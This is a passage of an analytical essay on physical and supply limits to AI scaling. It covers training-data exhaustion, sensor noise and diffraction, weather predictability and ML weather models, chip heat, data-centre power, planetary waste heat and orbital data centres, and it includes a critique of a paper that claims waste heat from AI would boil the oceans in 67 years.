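Much of this text is too poor or repetitive to be useful. Based on filtering experiments, the paper assumes that developers can train on 10 to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. A model can also train on the same text more than once, although it learns less from each pass. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues cap this at five times, because larger gains would take an impractical number of passes.

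A fifth of the indexed web, counted four times, comes to about 400 trillion tokens, which is the paper's estimate of the effective stock when it runs out. By this calculation, only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text. The 300 trillion tokens that would fit on forty hard drives are well within the estimate's uncertainty.

The paper finds that language-model datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the web's text grows by at most 10% a year. The largest dataset in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Combining the historical trend with a forecast based on computing power gives a median date of 2028 for using up the stock of text, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Training a compute-optimal model on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as training Grok 4. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, the text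 would run out about a year earlier.

The start of that range has arrived, but openly documented datasets are still much smaller than the stock. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens are about 8% of the 400 trillion available. If a dataset of that size grew 2.4-fold a year, it would match the stock in a little under three years, in 2029. Closed models may have used more data. The date does not depend much on the size of the stock, and the paper estimates that adding private text would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. According to the paper, developers probably could not use much of that text anyway, because of privacy, lower quality and the number of companies that control it.

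### What can replace it

In a 2024 study of growth until 2030, Epoch AI estimated that images, audio and video could triple the available data. Allowing for repeated passes and uncertain quality, it put the total at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This range is too wide to show whether data will stop growth this decade.

Models can also generate their own training data. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so volume is no obstacle, but quality is harder to maintain. *Will we run out of data?* reviews experiments showing that repeated training on a model's own output can make later output more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces this effect. Synthetic data works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games.

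Reinforcement learning relies on such checks, and it has become more important since that paper. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers needs more problems and more computation but no new web pages. Large developers publish little about how much synthetic text they use, so it is hard to tell how far such text has replaced human writing.

People could also write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, but no law of physics rules this out.

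None of these substitutes supplies facts that nobody has measured. A model can generate a million plausible descriptions of how a new drug affects the liver, and a program can check them for consistency, but finding out which one is true takes an experiment unless existing knowledge already implies the answer. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will at some point need to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge about it.

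### Photon noise

A camera measures brightness by counting photons, the particles of light. Photons from an ordinary source arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average will vary by about √N from one exposure to the next. It can therefore distinguish only about √N levels of brightness, which amounts to

log₂ √N = ½ log₂ N bits.

Each extra bit of precision takes four times as much light. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons can distinguish about 100 levels, or 6.6 bits. To get 12 bits, or 4,096 levels, it needs about 17 million photons. That many green photons carry only about 6 picojoules, but collecting them requires a brighter scene, a larger lens or a longer exposure.

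Good cameras already work at this limit in daylight. The best scientific sensors detect over 90% of incoming photons at their most sensitive wavelengths and add an error of only an electron or two per pixel, so better electronics would hardly improve a bright image.

The square-root rule assumes that photons arrive independently. LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves by comparing laser beams in two 4-kilometre arms, does better than the rule predicts by using squeezed light. This light has less randomness in the property that LIGO measures and more in one that it doesn't. At high frequencies, where photon noise would otherwise limit the detector, squeezing cuts the noise by up to about half. Losing photons restores the randomness, which makes much larger gains difficult.

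### Diffraction

Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small blur. The smallest angle between two points that an instrument can separate is about

θ = 1.22 λ/D,

where λ is the wavelength and D the width of the lens or mirror. The Hubble Space Telescope has a 2.4-metre mirror. For green light of 500 nanometres, θ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and Hubble comes close to this in practice. A satellite with the same mirror, looking down from 500 kilometres, could not separate details less than 13 centimetres apart.

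Phone cameras are near the same limit. A typical phone lens, with an f-number of 1.8, cannot project a pattern of green light finer than about one micrometre onto the sensor. Pixels half a micrometre wide are small enough to record that pattern, and the smallest pixels on sale are about that size. Smaller pixels on the same sensor would produce larger files but no more detail.

Diffraction sets a physical limit on resolution for a given wavelength and aperture, but engineers can change both. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes on several continents into one instrument almost as wide as the Earth. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, its resolution is about 10⁻¹⁰ radians, roughly 2,000 times finer than Hubble's.

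Microscopes can get past the limit in another way. An ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about 200 nanometres. Researchers can attach fluorescent molecules to a specimen and make only a few glow at a time. Each molecule still appears as a blur, but researchers can locate its centre far more precisely than the width of the blur, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N for N photons. With 100 photons per flash, the error is about 10 nanometres. The method is slow because one picture takes thousands of exposures.

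### Thermal noise in converters

Most sensors produce a voltage, which an analogue-to-digital converter turns into a number. The converter first stores the voltage on a small capacitor. Heat keeps the electrons moving at random, so the stored voltage has a random error with variance k_BT/C, where C is the capacitance. A larger capacitor reduces this error but takes more energy to charge.

For a wave that spans the full voltage range V, the ratio of signal power to noise power is S/N = CV²/(8k_BT). Filling the capacitor from a supply at voltage V takes CV². Combining the two gives the least energy per sample,

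E = 8k_BT × S/N.

Twelve-bit precision needs an S/N of about 25 million, so the minimum energy at room temperature is 0.8 picojoules, about 300 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. As with photons, each extra bit of precision quadruples the minimum energy. Shannon's formula for a fibre has the same logarithmic relation between bits and S/N.

The most efficient research converters use as little as about five times this minimum, but only at high precision and modest speeds. Converters that take billions of samples a second typically use hundreds or thousands of times the minimum. The formula also assumes that the converter fills its capacitor from a fixed supply and recovers none of the energy, so the minimum is a technology limit, although a broad one.

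Neither photon noise nor thermal noise limits the total amount of data. At the minimum energies these noise sources set, a quadrillion 12-bit samples would take about 7 kilojoules of light and electricity, much less than it takes to boil a cup of water. The samples would fill 1.5 petabytes, slightly more than 300 trillion tokens of text would.

### Data that takes time

Some data cannot be gathered faster than the process that produces it runs. A trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, however much is spent on sensors. If each run of a process takes T years, N copies running side by side deliver N/T results a year on average, but the first results still arrive only after T years. Following 10,000 patients for one year gives 10,000 patient-years of data, but no information about the second year of treatment.

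There is only one Earth's atmosphere to observe, and AI weather models train on about 40 years of global records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that such forecasting would need 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate assumed a method that searches the past for a day almost identical to today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Close matches are extremely rare. For example, if 30 independent features of the weather each had a one-in-ten chance of matching, only one day in 10³⁰ would match in all of them.

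Neural networks forecast well with 40 years of data because they don't need to find a matching day. They learn a smooth rule for how one state leads to the next, and they can apply what they learned from a storm in one region to similar storms elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that the training records leave out small, fast motions, which makes the remaining motions easier to predict. The estimate of 10³⁰ years applies only to forecasting by matching days.

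### Sensors that see the same thing

Extra sensors help less when they observe the same scene. If n sensors make independent errors, averaging them reduces the error by a factor of √n, so four sensors are worth one extra bit and sixteen are worth two. Sensors often share some of their errors, for example when fog obscures the view of every camera in a street. If any two sensors' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n sensors are worth only

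n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred sensors are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten.

Successive measurements also repeat much of the same information. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits a second, but compressed video can look good at 5 megabits a second. Compression removes over 99% of the bits, partly by discarding fine detail but largely because neighbouring pixels and frames are similar. Forecasts of rapid growth in sensor data, including the semiconductor industry's, are therefore weak evidence of how much new information there will be. A thousand cameras in different places usually provide much more new information than a thousand on one street corner.

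### The two-week limit of weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, finer measurement can gain little even when it adds real information. Meteorologists commonly call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal correlate with the actual ones at 0.6 or higher. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the useful range of the best forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Many researchers believe forecasts of daily weather cannot be useful much beyond two weeks.

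The basic reason is that errors grow exponentially. If an error e in the starting state doubles every T days and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts

t = T log₂(E/e).

Measuring ten times more accurately adds only 3.3T. If T is a day and a half, that makes five days.

This formula alone does not set a final limit, because every further tenfold improvement would add another five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the gains must shrink, since errors grow faster in smaller motions. In turbulence with the pattern of energy that researchers find in weather systems smaller than a few hundred kilometres, an eddy (a swirl of air) half as large turns over in 0.63 times as long. If each halving of the smallest eddy observed delays the loss of predictability by one turnover time, observing ever smaller eddies adds at most

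T₀ + 0.63T₀ + 0.40T₀ + … ≈ 2.7T₀,

where T₀ is the turnover time of the first eddy in the series. Even perfect measurement down to any finite size would therefore gain only a limited amount of time. Researchers often call this the butterfly effect, in a stricter sense than ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions. It depends on how energy is distributed among eddies. If energy fell steeply enough with size, small eddies would turn over no faster than large ones, and the sum would have no limit.

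*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who made a rough extrapolation from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

Simulations with modern physics-based models support a limit on weather forecasting not far beyond two weeks. Zhang and colleagues ran the leading European model, which divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 kilometres across, from six starting dates. They compared groups of ten forecasts that started with today's measurement errors against groups that started with errors a tenth as large. The smaller errors extended the range of the forecasts by up to five days. For a European cold spell in January 2016, even these nearly perfect starting states produced 15-day forecasts that differed from one another almost as much as random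 weather for the time of year.

*The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* reports similar results for 12 cases in which researchers reduced the errors in the starting conditions in steps, down to a thousandth of today's. Perfect starting conditions would extend useful forecasts by four or five days, and cutting today's errors by 90% would achieve nearly all of that gain. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with slightly different winds, so these results assume a perfect model.

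### What machine-learned models added

Models trained on past weather now match or beat physics-based forecasts on many measures with a tiny fraction of the computation. They are also another way to test the limit, but only if errors grow in them as they do in the real atmosphere.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this with Pangu-Weather, one of the first such models to compete with the best physics-based forecasts. They ran groups of forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured how far the winds diverged. When the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather behaved much like ICON, a physics-based model. When they were a thousandth as large, ICON's forecasts separated very quickly at first, but Pangu-Weather's did not. After three days, the energy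 of the differences between forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller in Pangu-Weather than in ICON. Taken at face value, the steady rate at which differences grew in Pangu-Weather would mean that weather has no final limit of predictability.

Vonich and Hakim used another machine-learned model, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They began with the recorded state of the atmosphere, ran a forecast, compared it with what happened and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020, which cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 cases, adjusted over longer periods, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical measurement errors.

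The method used the later weather to choose the starting state, so these were not ordinary forecasts. GraphCast's input contains roughly 10 million numbers, so the adjustments could compensate for the model's own faults as well as for measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running the adjusted states in Pangu-Weather. At four days the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so part of the gain was specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted input, which may explain some of the difference. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state, which uses no specific information about that case's later weather, reduced GraphCast's error by only 1 to 2%.

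Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors really ruin large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for 30 days. In their view, small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, and it may be correct for machine-learned models to leave out the rapid growth of those errors. But GraphCast represents the atmosphere on a grid of about 100 kilometres and contains no individual storms. The experiment shows that a smooth model can follow a month of real weather from a starting state chosen with hindsight, but not that better measurements of the atmosphere's true state would produce such a forecast.

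### Do the models get error growth wrong?

Later tests mostly confirm that AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, the fast growth of small initial errors. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) extended their test to models with several different designs. Some showed no fast initial growth. In others, the growth came from numerical noise, and some of these behaved differently when run on a different kind of processor. Design and size made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspect that the training data is the cause.

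Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that explanation on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different parts of the model's output. The networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, made good forecasts and showed no butterfly effect. In the networks trained on the full output, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the full equations, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

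The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the forecast by different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for 2.0 days, but small errors grew faster in the one-hour version. This evidence is weaker, because the one-hour version must run 24 times as often and can add an error each time. The one-hour version also produced small-scale variation that its training data hardly contained, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it reproduces the real butterfly effect.

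Models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts do somewhat better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that errors spread from small to large scales in all four models they tested, as theory predicts, but concluded that the models struggle with the errors' rapid early growth. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, that conclusion rests mainly on one model, NeuralGCM, because the other three started with differences already too large to grow further. This study and both of Selz and Craig's used the same starting date, 26 June 2021.

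The models' accuracy at today's error levels is therefore weak evidence of what perfect measurements could achieve. A more direct test would run Vonich and Hakim's adjusted starting states in a physics-based model, ideally one detailed enough to simulate individual storms. If those forecasts also stayed useful for a month, the case for a two-week limit would be much weaker. If they failed, the cause could be a mismatch between the two models rather than a two-week limit.

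## Total power and the removal of heat

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which has to leave the chip, then the building and finally the planet. Cooling limits how densely engineers can pack fast switches, but they can spread the same work over more chips. For large sites, the main difficulty now is getting connected to enough electricity, which is a supply limit. The planet's ability to shed heat is a law limit, and it is much further away. Raising the Earth's radiating temperature by 0.6 kelvin would take about 350 times the world's present electricity use, all of it from sources other than sunlight.

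### Heat from a chip

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, calculated how much heat the densest possible array of electronic switches would release. Each switch is an electron in one of two wells, with an energy barrier between them. If changing its state takes an energy E, quantum mechanics sets a minimum size and a minimum switching time:

size ≥ ħ/√(2mE) and time ≥ ħ/E,

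where m is the electron's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. With E at the Landauer limit for 300 kelvin, the switch is 1.5 nanometres wide and takes 0.04 picoseconds. A square centimetre holds 4.7 × 10¹³ such switches, which at full speed would release 3.7 megawatts. Electrons can also tunnel through so thin a barrier, so the barrier has to be higher, and the total rises to between 5 and 10 megawatts. The surface of the sun gives off about 6,000 watts per square centimetre.

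Known cooling methods remove far less. A chip loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference between it and its surroundings, and silicon circuits can't run much above 400 kelvin, so that difference is at most about 100 kelvin. In one early experiment, water pumped through microscopic channels in silicon removed 790 watts per square centimetre. Zhirnov and colleagues cite an estimated maximum of about 1,000 watts per square centimetre, but consider only several hundred achievable in practice because real chips have hot spots.

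An H100 draws about 700 watts and its processor measures 8.1 square centimetres, so it releases about 86 watts per square centimetre. Rubin has two processors of about 8 square centimetres each and draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so it releases 110 to 140 watts per square centimetre. Both results are slightly too high because some of the power goes to the memory beside the processor, but chips are still within about a factor of ten of the estimated maximum for cooling. They are much further from the CMOS limit on efficiency. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected 93 watts per square centimetre for 2016 and listed no known way to remove that much heat, but AI chips on sale today exceed that figure.

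This technology limit applies to heat per area, not to total computation. The figure of 5 to 10 megawatts comes mostly from assuming that each switch operates around 27 trillion times a second. At 7 gigahertz, the same array would release only 1,000 watts if each operation used Landauer's energy. Switches reliable enough for a real chip need 10 to 350 times that energy, so they would have to run at 20 to 700 megahertz to release no more heat. Engineers therefore have to trade density against speed.

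The calculation also assumes that each switch turns all its energy into heat. *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (2006) gives a similar example, in which devices one nanometre across, running at 100 gigahertz and each losing 0.1 electronvolts per cycle, would release 160 kilowatts per square centimetre. It then discusses whether computing a bit must release any minimum amount of energy. Reversible chips, which recover part of the energy, would also loosen the cooling limit.

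### Power for a data centre

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824, about San Diego's average demand. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 40% to these figures. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

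The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, or about two to seven sites the size of the completed Fairwater. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) traces this range to projections by the Electric Power Research Institute, in which power for the largest runs grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. Over five years, the difference between those two rates accounts for the fourfold range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumed that power would double every year and projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. It predicted severe problems with permits and equipment at that size, and suggested that companies might respond by spreading a run over several sites.

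The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so even 16 gigawatts is less than half a percent of that. The difficulty is delivering that much to one place. A new site needs transformers, a substation, high-voltage lines and power stations that can supply it when other demand peaks. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, writes that these connections and the wait for equipment often limit data centres more than the total supply of energy does. He cites projections that the average load of US data centres will grow from 20 gigawatts in 2023 to between 37 and 66 gigawatts in 2028. The grid would have to deliver an average of 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts more each year.

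The grid connection is a supply limit because all of this equipment is familiar technology that factories can make more of. Regulation partly determines who pays for it. Quartz (2026) reports that in November 2025 Virginia approved a rate class that makes large customers pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve, which discourages developers from reserving more than they need. Companies can also generate their own electricity. *A Phased Development Framework* studies data centres that start out off the grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the current expansion of US power infrastructure can probably support training runs of around 10 gigawatts, and that energy is unlikely to stop the growth of compute this decade.

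Removing the heat from a site also depends on equipment. Removing a gigawatt by evaporation alone would take about 410 litres of water a second, or 35,000 tonnes a day. Where water is scarce, operators can cool with air instead, but this requires larger equipment and more electricity.

### How waste heat warms the planet

The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 238 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface. It stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount into space. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ per unit area, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. Setting σT⁴ = 238 gives a radiating temperature of 255 kelvin. The ground is warmer, about 288 kelvin on average, because the atmosphere traps heat.

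If people release extra heat equal to a fraction x of the absorbed sunlight, the temperature has to rise until

T_new = T × (1 + x)^(1/4) ≈ T × (1 + x/4).

For x = 1%, the radiating temperature rises by a quarter of a percent, or 0.6 kelvin. The same formula gives a rise of 0.7 kelvin at the surface, where the temperature is 288 kelvin. The real warming would be larger because of feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground. One percent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre. If the climate responded to that as it does to greenhouse gases, it would eventually warm by nearly 2 kelvin.

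Over the whole planet, that one percent amounts to 1,200 terawatts, about 350 times the world's electricity generation, 60 times its total energy use, and more than 20,000 times what its data centres use. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat already matters in large cities, but it is negligible so far for the planet as a whole.

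The source of the energy makes a big difference. A nuclear plant, whether it uses fission or fusion, releases heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up in the fuel. If it turns a third of this heat into electricity, each joule of electricity adds three joules of heat to the planet. A solar panel uses energy that was already arriving, and it adds heat only if it reflects less sunlight than the ground did. In Balbi and Lingam's model, the added heat is

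Q = P × (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s),

where P is the power the panels absorb, A the share of sunlight the planet reflects and A_s the share the panels reflect. With perfectly black panels and A = 0.3, Q is 30% of P. Real panels turn only part of P into electricity. In a desert that reflects 30% of sunlight, a panel that reflects 10% and converts 22% adds about 0.9 joules of heat per joule of electricity. On ground as dark as the panel, it adds none.

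### The claim of 67 years to boiling

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that AI brings planetary limits within a human lifetime. Their formula is

t = k/r,

where r is the annual growth rate of energy demand and k is, for most of their limits, the logarithm of the headroom. It is the formula t = ln H / ln g in different notation. They apply it to five limits, with these results for r = 0.15:

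| Limit | Where growth has to stop | k | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy on Earth | Demand equals all the sunlight that reaches the planet | 9.1 | 61 |
| "Kelvin limit" | Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 10.0 | 67 |
| Non-renewable energy | Fusion has used up the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans | 22.0 | 147 |
| "Dyson limit" | Demand equals the sun's entire output | 30.6 | 204 |
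| "Asimov limit" | People would have to spread to new stars faster than light | 35.5 | 237 |

The physics behind the Kelvin limit is sound, but the 67-year estimate wrongly applies the 15% annual growth rate of data centres to the whole world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year. By the paper's own figures, world energy use has grown at about 2.1% a year since 1964, and at that rate k = 10 gives 467 years. If the calculation keeps the 15% rate but starts from the electricity data centres used in 2024, about 415 terawatt-hours or 1.5 exajoules, the headroom is over 400 times larger and the answer is 107 years.

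The paper also attributes 1.5% of the world's electricity to AI, but this seems to be the share of all data centres, including those that serve websites and store files. The paper's chart of the growth is titled "Global Data Center Capacity". If AI accounts for a quarter of the total, starting from AI's share alone adds another nine years.

A different error makes the estimate too long. The value k = 10.0 assumes that the Earth warms from its radiating temperature of 255 kelvin to 373 kelvin. The surface is already at 288 kelvin, and starting there lowers k to 9.3, which shortens the 67 years to 62 and the 107 years to 102.

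The planet would also become uninhabitable long before it reached boiling point, as the blogger dshr (2026) points out in *The Kelvin Limit*. Balbi and Lingam cite work suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 kelvin could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 kelvin could make large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals. At a surface temperature of around 330 kelvin, the planet could start losing its water to space. The next table uses their formula for surface warming, without feedbacks or the delay while the oceans warm up, and keeps the growth rate of 0.15.

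| Surface warming | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years, starting from all energy use | Years, starting from data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 kelvin | 1% | 27 | 68 |
| 6 kelvin | 9% | 42 | 82 |
| 12 kelvin | 18% | 47 | 87 |
| 42 kelvin | 72% | 56 | 96 |
| 85 kelvin (boiling) | 181% | 62 | 102 |

At this growth rate, the effect would go from barely noticeable to boiling the oceans in only about 35 years. But the rate, r = 0.15, comes from five years of data, and there is little reason to expect it to stay constant. It implies that demand doubles every 4.6 years. To boil the oceans after a century, data centres would have to use over 60,000 times the electricity the world generates today, and people would have to build half of that capacity in the last 4.6 years. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth, including electricity prices, more efficient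 hardware and a shortage of training text.

Their simulation of energy supply also leaves out the heat. It has fusion growing until the oceans' deuterium runs out in 2200. The paper's own formula implies that data centres alone would have boiled those oceans about 70 years earlier. The paper presents solar collection in space as the obvious next step. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that has applied to launch data-centre satellites.

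### More computation from the same power

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. They worry about the extra heat from fossil and nuclear power, but consider solar and wind safe because these only redirect energy already flowing through the climate. They also warn that ecosystems can change abruptly, so the planet may tolerate much less heat than a simple calculation suggests, but they don't quantify this limit. If such a threshold is close, greenhouse gases will probably push the climate past it first, since their effect is nearly 70 times that of all waste heat. At the historical growth rate of world energy use, waste heat would take about 190 years to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight.

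The more original part of their essay is about the energy AI could save. They express the planet's total heat output as today's level, minus the waste that AI eliminates elsewhere, plus the heat from AI itself. Their main example is shipping, where they claim that tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computation could find routes that save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. A tonne of fuel oil contains about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so the saving would be roughly 10,000 times the energy used by the computation. They give no source for either number, and a few favourable cases cannot establish the total for a whole economy.

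Savings like these may also encourage more use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Zhu and Zhu sketch four possible paths. Without AI, heat output grows with the economy until it reaches the planet's limit. With AI, society could keep the savings and stay below today's level, use them for more computing and return to about today's level, or keep expanding until almost no margin is left below the limit. Their curves illustrate the argument and do not come from data.

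More efficient chips also produce less heat for the same computation. Nachtrieb and Smith write that efficiency cannot bypass the Kelvin limit. This is true of energy use, but efficiency can still increase the computation done within the limit. The planet limits power, and computation equals power multiplied by time and FLOP per joule. If chip efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, computation can grow by 29% a year with no increase in power.

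Chip efficiency can't keep improving forever, because Rubin is only 120 to 310 times less efficient than the estimated CMOS limit. It is also improving much too slowly for the growth that developers want. Even a 300-fold gain, if it arrived all at once, would cover only about three and a half years of growth in training compute at the current rate of fivefold a year. Efficiency gains can postpone a limit on power, but so far power for the largest training runs has more than doubled every year even as chips became more efficient.

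### Data centres in orbit

A computer in orbit can avoid both the grid and the planet's heat balance, because it makes its own electricity from sunlight and radiates most of its heat into space. With no air or water to carry heat away, radiation is the only way to cool it. At 300 kelvin, each square metre of an ideal surface radiates

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 459 watts,

so a gigawatt needs 2.2 square kilometres of surface. A flat panel that radiates from both sides provides this with an area of about 1.1 square kilometres. Hotter radiators can be smaller. At 370 kelvin, a temperature at which Elon Musk says AI chips can run, the panel shrinks to 0.47 square kilometres.

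Practical designs need more area because real surfaces radiate less than ideal ones and also absorb heat from the sun and the Earth. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) assumes that one side radiates 370 watts per square metre at 20 to 30 °C, or 2.7 square kilometres per gigawatt. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a small unit that sheds 2 kilowatts through a panel of 2 by 3 metres, or 3 square kilometres per gigawatt. Turyshev's main example needs 2.5 square kilometres of radiators per gigawatt and more than twice that area of solar panels, at 5.6 square kilometres. Both areas grow in proportion to power, so the physics of cooling does not set a maximum size.

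The mass of all this equipment matters more. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt for the whole spacecraft. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it could compete with data centres on the ground only if building and launching it cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. He estimates that a dedicated Falcon 9 launch currently costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit, excluding the satellite. At such prices, launching one gigawatt of capacity would cost about $136 billion. A complete gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 to $60 billion, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026).

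Van Berkel calculates a launch cost of only $2 billion, using the price of $200 per kilogram that he expects from SpaceX's Starship and Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev's mass figure is four times as high, which would raise the cost to $8 billion, still a modest amount. The economic case therefore depends mostly on cheaper rockets and lighter satellites, which are questions of technology and supply.

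Networking is harder to fix for large training runs. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of similar power, each linked by laser to its nearest neighbours. On the ground, the amount of data that can pass between one half of the network and the other grows in proportion to the number of racks, N. For N satellites, it grows only as √N in a flat grid and as N^(2/3) in a cube. That gives about 89 links for the flat grid and 400 for the cube, compared with at least 4,000 on the ground. Training can avoid some of this traffic by exchanging data mainly between neighbours, but van Berkel concludes that the largest training runs are unlikely to be competitive in orbit. He considers it feasible to run finished models there.

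Launching satellites also releases heat on Earth, and Zhu and Zhu warn that each satellite must run long enough to make up for it. By a rough estimate, that takes about five months, and satellites in low orbit typically last five years. The estimate assumes that a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt and that a Starship burns about 1,200 tonnes of methane to lift 200 tonnes, which releases 300 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. The satellites' re-entry could be a bigger problem. Van Berkel cites simulations in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year leave enough aluminium oxide to change temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5 kelvin. Musk's plans would eventually bring down at least a hundred times as much.

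Several companies are nevertheless pursuing data centres in orbit. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched an H100 GPU into orbit and trained a small model on it, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. SpaceX applied in February 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that in this filing SpaceX envisages adding 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year, and that Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites. China's Adaspace is working on similar plans.

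Google launched its first test satellite for Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that experiments will run for a year. The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, about one kilowatt of solar panels. Scripps News reports that the chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool off. An ideal panel of about one square metre could radiate a kilowatt continuously at 300 kelvin, so the pauses probably reflect the design of this small satellite.

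Jewett (2026) reports in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* that Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links and has booked a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. Google's long-term design puts 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of one kilometre. The company estimates that such clusters could become economically feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram.

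## Which limit binds first, and what that would mean for learning

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, shortages of electricity, chips or money will probably slow that growth around 2030, well before any law of physics does. Losses from moving data and a shortage of human-written text could slow it two or three years earlier, but developers have ways around both. Even a firm ceiling on compute would not by itself limit what models can do, because better training methods get more out of each operation.

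### The limits side by side

The table starts in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and takes that model's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as its baseline. It uses t = ln H / ln g with two growth rates: fivefold, the recent trend for the largest language models, and 2.5-fold, the growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Three rows assume 10 gigawatts for 100 days, or 8.6 × 10¹⁶ joules, and that all of this energy goes into arithmetic at full utilisation.

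| Limit | Kind | FLOP | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
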